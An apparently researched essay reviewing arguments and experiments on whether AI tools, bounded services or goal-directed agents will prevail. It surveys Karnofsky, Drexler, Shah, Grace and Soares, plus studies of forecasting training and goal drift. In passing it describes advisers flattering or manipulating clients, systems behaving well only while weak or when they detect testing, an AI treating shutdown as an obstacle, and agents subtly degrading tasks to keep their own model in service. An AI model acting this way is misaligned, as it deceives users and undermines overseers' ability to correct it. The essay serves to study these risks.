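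Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent must contain a predictor, but not that good prediction requires an agent or that acting is the best way to learn. In their experiment, the agent learned about an artificial world of 20 states from records of random actions, so it chose none of its data. Yet the model the researchers recovered from it grew more accurate as the records grew longer and the agent mastered longer goals. They also caution that their theorem shows only that the agent has a world model, not that it uses the model to plan.

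Engineers can keep the two parts separate or combine them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate agents' environments, tries both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions have become less clearly separated in recent systems.

A predictive model can also stop being one once people use it. Branwen notes that drivers act on Google Maps' forecasts and so change the traffic being forecast. If Google also adjusts the service to increase usage, as Branwen assumes, it is rewarding the program for the effects of its answers. The program then no longer meets the definition of a predictive model, even though it still only displays routes.

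### What outcome training does for forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of the learning argument because the product is only an answer. Researchers take questions about events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. The model reasons about each question and gives a probability, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error used in the traffic-jam example. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Developers train these systems on outcomes, but the events are already over, so the systems, like the traffic model, can score well only by being accurate.

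Training on outcomes does improve forecasts. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), it raised the accuracy of two models by 7 to 10 per cent. The comparison included copies trained on randomly assigned outcomes, so the gain did not come just from reading more text. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave a small model headlines selected in advance. Its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 after training, with seven answers combined into one forecast. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and prices on the betting site Polymarket scored 0.151.

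The small model had already been trained on reasoning written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning, so this was not a clean comparison with text prediction. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They included Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that had not been through reinforcement learning, and training raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points. The data had to be prepared carefully, because training made a model worse when hints of the answers remained in the questions.

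The models that Chandak and colleagues tested did not choose what to read. A fixed search procedure gave them five short news extracts per question, which improved their accuracy by 9 to 18 per cent. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been to combine an off-the-shelf language model with a specialised way of gathering information. Afifi and colleagues report that when Mantic's researchers trained a model on forecasting, it gained 7 points with research supplied in the prompt and 3 points without it.

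Afifi and colleagues let their model do its own research during training. Its Brier score was slightly better than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions. This lead means little, since answering 50 per cent every time would have beaten both. The improvement in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is more informative. The calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 with search. It also fell from 0.170 to 0.103 in a separate run without search, so the model evidently did not need to gather information to learn how confident to be.

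Ye and colleagues measured the two skills separately. They collected the articles a model found before and after training, then gave each set to models that could not search. This let them vary the articles and the model reading them one at a time. Their questions often had more than two possible answers, so their Brier scores run higher than in the other studies, and only the differences between scores matter here.

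| Change | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model reads its own articles instead of none | 0.099 |
| Untrained model reads the trained model's articles instead of its own | 0.016 |
| Trained model replaces the untrained one, with the same articles | 0.058 to 0.060 |

Having articles to read mattered most. About four fifths of the gain from training came from the model using evidence better, and one fifth came from searching better. The proportions could differ in fields where evidence is harder to find than in a news archive.

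### How much of the advantage requires action

A system can gain most of the learning advantage demonstrated so far without changing anything outside the computer. Branwen counts many internal choices as actions, including which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. Language models that only predict text already make the first of these choices, through a mechanism called attention. Self-play in a simulator and practice on problems with checkable answers also take place inside the computer. A firm can use all of these methods to build a better adviser and still leave every decision to its customers.

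A model that searches for information reaches outside the computer, but it normally reads records without changing them. The model also needn't direct the search itself, since a fixed search program or a person can supply much of the same evidence. The forecasting results therefore give firms a good reason to train models on outcomes, but only a modest reason to let them direct their own research.

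Experiments are necessary when no record or simulator contains the answer, as with an untested dose. The program can still propose the next dose and leave a technician to decide whether to test it. Choosing experiments well makes human approval more practical, because a person might have ten to approve instead of a thousand. Bengio and colleagues want a non-agentic AI to help choose experiments in much this way. Approval becomes impractical when learning takes many thousands of quick trials, as it may for a robot learning to grip. The robot must act unsupervised while it learns, though its owner could confine the trials to a laboratory and stop the learning before putting it to work.

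Some apparent gains in learning are gains in control. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video a user would watch to one trained by reinforcement learning. Branwen quotes the lead researcher calling this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The researcher attributed the improvement to accounting for the effects of recommendations, which let the system "lead the users toward a different state". Steering users is valuable to a company that wants to change what people watch, but it does little for a customer who only wants an accurate forecast.

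## Why tools and bounded services may win

Some writers think people want to keep reading, checking and approving what AI systems produce, and that firms would often lose by taking away this role, which those who argue for agents treat as a source of delay. Karnofsky based his case for keeping this role on how existing software works, and the engineer Eric Drexler based his on how firms develop products. A group of economists argues that human judgement becomes more valuable as machines make forecasts cheaper.

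### Karnofsky's default

Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records that nearly all software could run as a tool and usually did, and that it kept surpassing people in new fields while still working as a tool. In a very capable system, the user's freedom to adjust or reject an answer becomes a safeguard, because the user can examine the predictions before anyone acts on them.

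Tallinn expected competition to erode this arrangement. If several groups owned powerful planning programs, he argued, each would want to cut the time its program spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky replied that even a greedy and unethical owner would use the program for advice on gaining power. Letting it freely rewrite itself and act in the world, he said, would be "the last thing I'd want to do". Owners who want power have a selfish reason not to hand it to a machine, but this reason hardly applies to a coding agent that its owner can stop at any time.

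Other critics pointed out that a good planner needs fresh data, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would work from a fixed set of data and, if more would help, would display what to collect and why. People could later let the tool skip particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible engineering, but a firm that drops one check after another may end up with an agent, even if each decision followed Karnofsky's rule.

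### Answers that users cannot check

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* questions several parts of Karnofsky's pseudocode, including the command that reports the best action to the user. Google Maps can explain a route by drawing it, but when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A medical planner might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, but no one could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold into the right shape. The user would still decide whether to follow such a recommendation, but without being able to check the reasons for it.

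Programmers could require the plan to be understandable, but the program would then have to choose among explanations, and they would have to decide how it scores them. Yudkowsky finds a fault in each obvious rule:

- **Accuracy of the user's expectations.** A prediction can score well by making itself true. In a reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost.
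- **Goodness of the final outcome.** A useful falsehood can score higher than the truth.
- **The user's happiness.** The program may score well by persuading the user to take drugs.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) offers a partial solution, although he is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of oracles and not to Yudkowsky. He proposes scoring advice by the result it would have if the client followed it. Suppose the client accepts a plan with probability q, and the plan is worth v if accepted and zero otherwise. An adviser trained on actual results maximises qv and can raise its score by pressing or flattering the client, whereas one trained on results given acceptance maximises only v.

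Suppose the best plan is worth 100 and clients accept it half the time, while a worse but more flattering plan is worth 80 and clients accept it nine times in ten. The expected results are 50 and 72, so an adviser scored on results recommends the flattering plan. An adviser scored on the plan's value if accepted recommends the best one, because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score. Drexler also proposes that the adviser present several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client weigh them.

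This removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't make a tree of billions of moves readable. Clients can sometimes test advice they don't understand, as when a laboratory makes a recommended protein to see whether it works, but they can't run a trial of a strategy for a particular war. Drexler also concedes that an honest adviser may not sell. Developers competing for users have an incentive to offer the most appealing advice, even if it is harmful. So even if the market chooses tools over agents, the advice could still be manipulative.

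### A plan to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong worried that, for almost any goal, a very capable tool's best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the tool itself is an unusually valuable one. This step need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve copying the tool's software into another design, or having people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

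One reader suggested telling the tool to complete a finite task and stop. Armstrong answered that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan may still turn it into an agent. The same reader remarked that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu. This reply is better than it looks, because a route planner searches only among routes and so cannot propose building an agent. Armstrong's argument applies to a planner that can propose anything, like the one Karnofsky imagined, but has little force against a service that can produce only one kind of output. Armstrong said he could construct a toy case in which the argument held, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

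The argument also depends on Branwen's claim that an agent would serve the owner better than an adviser. Owners who believe this can build agents without waiting for a tool to recommend it. Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Karnofsky's rule for dropping proven checks permits this process. Satisfied users who gradually turn tools into agents threaten his forecast more than a plan that makes the change all at once.

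### A service for each task

In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler starts from the tasks that people want done. He notes that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks that AI can increasingly perform. Once AI has automated enough of these tasks, developers can produce a new service whenever somebody wants one. Drexler calls the eventual result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do whatever an AGI could do, although no single service would do everything.

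His standard example, translation, shows that a system can have extensive knowledge of the world without having goals in it. The system takes in text and produces a translation, and the task is then over. A better translator may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will apply this knowledge only to translating.

Larger jobs require several services. Drexler describes how they could design a machine:

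1. A conversational service turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description.
2. Another service converts the description into technical specifications, which the client can revise.
3. A design service generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. It stores useful partial designs in a shared library.
4. Other services help people to screen the best designs and compare them with competing proposals before anyone builds them.

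A system of many services also needs a way to choose one for each job. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. With just two numbers, the first for translation and the second for law, a request to translate a German contract might be (0.8, 0.6), a translation service (1, 0) and a contract-checking service (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the translator 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and the contract checker 0.6, so the translator gets the job. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and the retailer Alibaba was already using this method to match customers to products from among billions of items. If no service is close enough to the request, a slower and more expensive service develops a new one.

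This arrangement lets a firm's engineers test each part separately, reuse parts that work, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. A single agent with the same range of abilities would have to divide the work internally in much the same way, where engineers could not easily inspect it. Drexler concludes that buyers would gain little from combining the parts into one self-modifying agent with goals of its own.

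Drexler accepts that incentives favour some systems that act unsupervised, but he denies that they favour systems with open-ended goals. His services include "stable, task-oriented AI agents", and he expects AI to control missile guidance and fast trading, where a person would be too slow. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could choose from a short list, or approve in advance how machines should respond to an emergency.

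### Improving AI without a self-improving agent

Drexler thinks AI progress could accelerate without any program that has its own improvement as a goal. Many writers had assumed that AI would become extremely capable when one system began rewriting itself, but he thinks this misunderstands how technology improves. One team finds a better training method, another builds a faster component, and a third uses both in a product. AI could take over each of these jobs, and the improved tools would speed up the next round of research. Drexler adds that a system able to rewrite itself could also write other AI systems, so developers would first use it for ordinary development work. Karnofsky had similarly suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a new tool.

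Drexler also answers the argument from Amdahl's law. He distinguishes participating in research from guiding it and monitoring it. People who participate perform a step in the process, so the next step has to wait for them. The process doesn't need to wait in each round for people who guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or for people who monitor what it produces and intervene if something looks dangerous.

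Monitoring without delay works best for basic research, because a new training method affects nobody until someone uses it in a product. Drexler accepts that many products will need extensive human involvement, and that involvement causes delay. Such monitoring also protects people only if the monitors notice a problem in time to stop it.

Drexler also argues that strong optimisation keeps a system on its task, because doing anything else would waste computing power. This holds for waste that developers measure and penalise. But if general planning helps a system score well on a narrow task, optimisation may strengthen that planning. So Carlsmith's warning that intensive training could produce unintended planning also applies to services.

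Comprehensive services could make the dangerous kind of agent easier to build, and Drexler thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He attributes this to scientific curiosity and a long-standing wish to create human-like machines. He considers economic and military competition stronger motives, but thinks they create demand for particular services and do not in themselves require such agents.

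### Whether services can compete with a single system

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He doubts that services will remain competitive afterwards, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

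Ngo used his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide well. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold this understanding while another did the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so separate services might duplicate much of one another. A single system that picked up new tasks quickly would avoid the cost of retraining.

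In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, but he expected a unified agent to outperform those services later. He based the second prediction on end-to-end training, in which developers train one system to go from raw input to final output without designing the stages in between. This had outperformed more structured methods in vision and language, and robotics seemed to be going the same way.

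Drexler's report allows for end-to-end training within a service and treats coordination as one more service. He cites a 2017 translation system as evidence that even apparently indivisible tasks get divided. A managing component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, and these specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. This example supports Ngo's view as much as Drexler's. Ngo accepts modules, but he thinks systems will be uncompetitive if people have to specify or understand what each module does. The small networks had specialised in peculiar features of grammar and meaning, and dividing the work among them made the system more efficient but no easier to inspect.

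Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth than Drexler about how developers build AI. A single pretrained model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, whereas Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He was more accurate about how people use AI. A firm can run the same model separately for each task, with limits on its time, tools and memory, so that each run is a bounded service. However, copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, which makes them worse at catching one another's errors than the independent systems Drexler had in mind.

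Coordination is a harder problem for the services model. Ngo points out that the service overseeing a large project would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services to pursue its goal. Ngo thinks Drexler would probably build this overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

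Ngo also expects firms to remove chief executives who can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or on the way another AI carries it out. The resulting system might then receive an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. However, Drexler predicts in his report that senior people will keep their authority, because handing over ever more important decisions brings increasing risk and little benefit. That gives executives a good reason to refuse, but shareholders may be the ones who decide. Drexler acknowledges that leaders could lose their authority if more powerful people stopped trusting them.

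### Cheap prediction and human judgement

*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper coffee increases the demand for sugar. On this account, cheaper prediction increases the demand for judgement, meaning the work of deciding how much each possible result matters. In the expected-utility formula, the machine supplies the probabilities and people supply the utilities.

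Suppose a bank loses £200 on every fraudulent card payment it lets through. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the bank can't tell which, blocking a payment saves 20p on average. Offending an honest customer costs more than that, so the bank lets every payment through and doesn't need to know the exact cost. Now suppose a predictive model picks out payments with a 10 per cent chance of fraud. Blocking one of these saves £20 on average but stops an honest customer nine times in ten, so it is worthwhile only if each wrongly blocked payment costs the bank less than about £22. The better forecast therefore makes it valuable to estimate that cost.

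If the model could identify fraud with certainty, the bank would block only the fraudulent payments, and the estimate would no longer matter. Better prediction can therefore make judgement more or less valuable, depending on the case, as the three economists found in later formal work.

The bank, like the engineers of a fuel controller, can exercise its judgement once and then let its software block suspicious payments without asking anyone. The economists' argument gives firms a reason to employ people to make judgements, but not necessarily to consult them about every decision. It supports tools most strongly where nobody can state the values in advance, such as when a patient must choose between treatments with different side effects.

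### Control as a condition of sale

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that businesses have their own reasons to keep AI under control. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, and firms to trust a system with major tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put a similar system in charge of a factory.

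Firms can control a system in this sense without having a person approve every action. They can audit it, limit its access, install automatic cut-outs and make its changes reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such control to make up a growing share of human work. Their forecast therefore allows for agents that do a great deal on their own, as long as people can limit and correct them.

The market can reject poorly controlled products only if buyers can recognise them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have since proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A buyer who sees only an accuracy score could easily choose an agent that is right on average but fails unpredictably.

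*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, rejects the assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Testing systems on minor tasks works if their behaviour on those tasks predicts how they will behave with more power. A robot that steals paperclips would fail the test, but a system could pass if it behaved well only while it had little power or detected that someone was testing it.

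## Why markets may reward autonomy without lasting goals

A firm may want a system that acts without approval without needing it to have its own purposes. Rohin Shah, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this possibility in a series of essays in 2018 and 2019. He expected people to build goal-directed AI by default because it would be economically efficient, but denied that intelligence or rationality made this inevitable. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he urged researchers to look for designs that would be efficient without optimising for a single goal over the long term. Shah therefore uses "goal-directed" to mean something close to having a lasting goal, and he counts a program that imitates how a person acts as an agent but not a goal-directed one.

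### Shah's reasons for and against

Shah argues that an AI built to help people achieve their goals need not have goals of its own, because efficiency requires only that the person and the AI together pursue a goal. For example, a manager could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan and carry out that day's work with no aim beyond it. He concedes that if the AI is far more intelligent than its user, the user probably does best to delegate nearly every decision, and the AI may then look goal-directed.

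Shah thinks a better argument for goal-directed AI is that people want systems that exceed human performance. A system that searches for ways to achieve a result can find methods no person has thought of, as AlphaGo did with move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Shah knows of few other ways to surpass people. But AlphaGo's planning ended with each game, so its success gives firms a reason to train systems on outcomes and let them plan within a task, but not to give them goals that last beyond it.

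In theory, reinforcement learning produces a system that maximises its reward for the rest of time. Shah observed that the systems of 2019 mostly repeated behaviour that had worked in training, and that they were trained in separate episodes, each with its own score. He doubted that the method could produce an AI chief executive, because each episode would take far too long. One reader worried that a system might learn to value something for its own sake and keep pursuing it after the episode ended. Another answered that training would select against such a system, since effort spent on later episodes would reduce its reward in the current one. However, this works only if the system acts on its longer aim during training, because a system that waits until afterwards loses no reward.

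Shah gave little weight to two other arguments. The first is that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed. But humans are a single case, and evolution produced them through a crude search that developers need not copy. The second is that a goal makes a system predictable, much as a spectator can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves. Shah replied that developers usually know much more about a system than just its goal, and that being able to predict a catastrophe is a poor reason to build the system that causes it.

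### Short plans, correction and imitation

Shah's simplest alternative is to limit planning to a day or even an hour. One service could draw up a long-term plan within an hour, and another could spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for whatever runs next. He warned that very powerful planning would probably be unsafe even over a day.

Another alternative is a corrigible system, which lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Shah describes an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would let its user give a new instruction even if that prevented it from finishing the old one. Developers intend today's coding agents to work roughly this way.

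To imitate a goal-directed person in an unfamiliar situation, an AI must apparently work out what would serve that person's goal. One reader argued that this makes the AI goal-directed too. Shah replied that if the person drops goal X for goal Y and the AI follows, the AI was directed at whatever the person wanted rather than at X. If the AI is unsure whether the person would take some new resource, it also has reason to find out before taking it.

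The cryptographer Wei Dai doubted that these designs would survive competition. He argued in the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", while the alternatives must be made both efficient and safe, and may end up resembling such agents anyway. Shah answered that a real chance of catastrophe also makes a system less efficient, so the alternatives have a lower standard to meet if developers understand the danger. He admitted that developers might underestimate the danger or be racing one another.

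Dai also gave reasons why some buyers might want an AI with lasting goals. People with different interests could pool their resources under an AI if they had all checked that its goals were a fair compromise between their values. Someone who feared manipulation might want an AI that kept to its original aims even if its owner was corrupted. These are among the few incentives that favour lasting goals directly, but they depend on verifying a system's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably for a language model.

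### The money pump

Many writers on AI had come to expect agents with lasting goals for a different reason, based on the theory of rational choice. One account, Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), centres on the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing in return.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The academic starts with A and pays the dean $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

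No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which would make U(A) greater than itself. An agent with a consistent utility function pays only to move to an option with higher utility, so a series of these trades can never return it to where it started.

Shah had often heard people argue from this that a superintelligent AI will be rational, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore seek power and resources to serve its goals. He objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 for making exactly those twitches and 0 for anything else. Consistency alone therefore cannot show that a system has goals in a sense that should worry people. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this logic but suggests that it misses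 an important connection between consistency and goals.

The money pump argument is also weaker than it seems. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that such arguments depend on substantive assumptions, at least one of which is probably false. In the example, the academic could foresee where the swaps lead and refuse the first one.

### Grace's force towards goals

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thought that Shah had answered the wrong question. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argued that inconsistent preferences create an incentive to change, which makes some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. The system or its makers might correct its preferences, or more consistent competitors might displace it.

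In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. If the program prefers more money and better access but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, although an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. Grace expects correcting such inconsistencies to produce a less wasteful version of the same program, which will therefore pursue its aims more effectively. She does not know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

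Grace and Shah disagreed less than their titles suggest. In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished a system that weakly has goals, because outcomes sometimes influence its decisions, from one that strongly has them and pursues outcomes consistently. Shah agreed that there is some pressure from weak goals to strong ones, but disputed the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Richard Ngo added that nobody knows what maximising expected utility means for the inner workings of a real system. He compared it to health points in a video game, which follow neat rules but would be little help in designing an artificial liver.

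For a firm, the force Grace describes is an incentive to stop waste. The owner of the gym program would pay to have it weigh money against access the same way every time. That consistency makes the program better at the task but doesn't require it to have goals about gyms when the user asks for something else. A firm's assistant can even buy shares for one client and sell them for another without being inconsistent, as long as it serves each client's wishes properly.

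### How much agency a market would buy

A year later, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asked how far the pressure would go. No real system is an exact utility maximiser, so every agent is at most what she calls a pseudo-agent. Her spectrum runs from near an ordinary thermostat to near a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by funding research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. A large set of if–then rules might tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it or trying to make itself more consistent.

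Agency is valuable because the user can state an objective and leave the choice of strategy to the system. But people struggle to state exactly what they want, and when they get it slightly wrong, a system closer to a true maximiser departs further from their wishes. Grace concludes that the most profitable amount of agency is probably well short of the maximum, though higher than society would choose, because some of the harm falls on others. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to those who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

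She also doubts that a system trying to become consistent will always succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

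A published reply to Grace's essay calls a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, whatever its inner workings. It argues that economic pressure clearly favours such systems, since people buy AI to get things done, and that the objectives will become harder. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party must win against that AI. Grace's rule-following system could drive a car, but a system that achieves what all of humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, find new methods. The reply warns that many of those methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

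This is a good argument that firms will want autonomous systems with inventive plans, but it does not show that they will want those systems to have lasting goals. One reader of the reply noted that reliability also implies control, and that modern cars are both more powerful and safer than early ones. Grace's essay sketched a future in which most demand was for systems that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about, which looks less likely now that coding agents sell well. She also described an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, with strategic plans but no drive to control everything, and many companies would still like to buy such a system.

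### Soares on wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denies that firms can have autonomous systems without something like lasting goals. When people said that language models had turned out not to want much, he replied that the models were also poor at long tasks, and that the two facts were more or less the same.

His argument is about behaviour, not feelings. Long real-world projects keep running into surprises, and a system that switches to a new aim at each obstacle will fail. One that succeeds must therefore keep returning to its target. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to speak of its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

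Soares adds that an AI's target may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and friends who admired them, and they invented contraception. If an AI became very good at overcoming obstacles in pursuit of the wrong target, it would treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

Coding agents now persist through long tasks, so in Soares's sense they already want to finish them. Soares and Shah disagree about whether this persistence has to extend beyond the user's current instruction. A good builder works around a late delivery and a broken crane, but stops when the client cancels the house. Persisting past obstacles and stopping on request are both useful to a customer, and Soares does not prove that an agent can't do both. His argument about training is stronger, because developers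 who reward only success on long tasks may not notice which goal the agent has learned.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models worked. They therefore expect occasional industrial accidents from unpredictable behaviour more than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their measure covers only failures, whereas Soares is concerned with what a system is aiming at when it succeeds.

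### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a team that included Shah, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they have been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, and the model's measured skill should produce 17 cm. If it achieves 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of the expected 2 cm over random choices, so it scores 0.75. The researchers estimated each model's skill from separate tests of the subtasks. They ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

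Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Each reading of a block's height was noisy, and models took fewer readings when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, then built its towers from one measurement of each. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The researchers ran their tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the study shows that a model can fail to use its full ability in pursuing a goal.

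*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents stick to a goal under pressure. Language models managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Messages from colleagues and news stories then pushed them towards the opposite goal. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget in stocks that suit the goal falls below its level in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2. With a plainly worded instruction, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more forceful instruction reduced drift substantially, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

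Newer models drifted less in a similar simulation by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026). Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already mismanaged, several continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the tests.

Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to require low emissions for the next ten. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-235B's behaviour than a lasting goal is that it was continuing the pattern in its context, regardless of which model had started it.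 It also adopted the drift in GPT-4o-mini's record.

Models differ in how readily they change goals without new instructions. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could abandon a goal for a better alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The model persisted with its goals within the task, but this was not useful even there.

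*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models also have fewer circular preferences, and that a utility function describes their choices more accurately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports few circular preferences as well, but finds that choices depend partly on economically irrelevant features. Both results fit Grace's idea of a force towards consistency, though they concern what models choose when asked, which may differ from what the models would work to bring about.

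### Telling persistence from a lasting goal

An agent that follows an instruction for a long time and an agent with a lasting goal behave alike while the instruction remains in place, but they should behave differently once it changes or ends.

| Situation | Follows instructions for a long time | Has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the task | Finds another way | Finds another way |
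| The user clearly replaces the instruction | Switches | Keeps working for the old outcome, or only appears to switch |
| A new session begins and nobody mentions the outcome | Ignores it | Still favours it |
| Doing an unrelated task slightly worse would advance the outcome | Does the task properly | Sometimes does it worse |

The last row offers the clearest evidence. Researchers could give an agent many unrelated purchasing tasks, each with one supplier that is slightly too expensive. In half of the tasks, choosing that supplier would also help keep the agent's own model in service. If the agent chose the expensive supplier in 8 per cent of those tasks and 2 per cent of the others, and the gap remained under different wordings and users, that would be good evidence of an aim nobody had asked for. Without memory, a system cannot carry a user's goal from one session to the next, so an aim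 that appears in fresh sessions must come from training.

None of the experiments above goes this far. The reversal test covers the second row, but the model could still read the record of its earlier trades. Everitt and colleagues state that they measured only goals given in the prompt, not any that training may have instilled.

Behaviour can also make an agent look more or less goal-directed than it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate simple mazes. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games. An observer might have mistaken this habit for a goal. The researchers also trained a second program to reconstruct the model's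 picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal were errors about where things were.

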